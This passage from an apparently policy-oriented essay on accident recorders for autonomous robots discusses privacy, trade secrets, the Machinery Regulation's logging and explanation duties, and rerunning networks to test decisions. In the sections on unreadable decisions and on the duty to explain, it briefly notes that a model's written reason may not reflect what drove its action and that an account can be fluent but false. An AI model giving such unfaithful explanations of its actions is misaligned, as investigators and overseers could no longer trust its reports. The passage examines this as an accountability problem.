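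One response is to limit who may see the data and for what purpose, as the Machinery Regulation does. But a limit strict enough to keep out a curious employer may also keep out the person the robot injured. Kunze and colleagues suggest a finer control, in which the question-answering software can consult only facts that are appropriate for the person asking. That protects people from other users of the software, but not from anyone who can copy the memory. Recording only around events reduces the risk more reliably, because it leaves less data to leak.

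Manufacturers, by contrast, worry that a detailed log of inputs and decisions could help a competitor work out how a controller behaves. Giving the data to an authority in confidence addresses much of this concern, because a trusted investigator can publish its findings without publishing the log. But confidentiality also keeps outsiders from seeing the data, as with NHTSA's unpublished counts of Waymo's school-bus incidents. A manufacturer could protect its source code and still disclose what the machine detected, what it decided and when.

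### When the decision is not a readable variable

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers a robot with an "ethical governor", a program that applies ethical rules to the robot's decisions. The paper predicts that a record of the governor's internal states would let investigators discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible for a rule-based program, as the belief-and-goal programs show, except when the error began in the sensors. A vision-language-action model has no variable that means "obstacle on the right", so the recorder's decision field would have to stay empty or hold something else.

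A manufacturer might fill it with the model's written reason. The record would then look complete, even though that reason may have had little effect on the action, as with the driving models.

A better reply is to record enough to rerun the network, which means its exact inputs, its outputs, the software version and any random numbers it used. An engineer could then remove an object from the images and see whether the action changes. The Machinery Regulation partly meets this need by requiring a log of software versions, but a version number is no use unless the manufacturer has also kept the network itself. The decision data may also be deleted after one year, while the version log is kept for five. Rerunning the network shows which inputs mattered, but it doesn't give a reason in words.

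### A duty to record and a duty to explain

A company can satisfy a duty to record by storing gigabytes of uninterpreted numbers, whereas a duty to explain requires an account that somebody can understand. However, a company could appear to satisfy the duty to explain by giving a fluent but false account.

The Machinery Regulation contains a modest version of the duty to explain. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy should tell operators "what it is going to do and why", in a form they can understand. Operators include the people who clean, move and repair the machine, but not bystanders. The requirement concerns planned actions, so it gives nobody a right to an explanation after an accident. The sections on communication and recording also do not require the machine's stated reason to match the data it stores.

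The 2022 draft has a field for the robot's replies to people, which the recorder can store along with sensor readings. If a robot told a cleaner that it had stopped because someone was in the way, an investigator could look for that person in the image and distance readings from the same moment.
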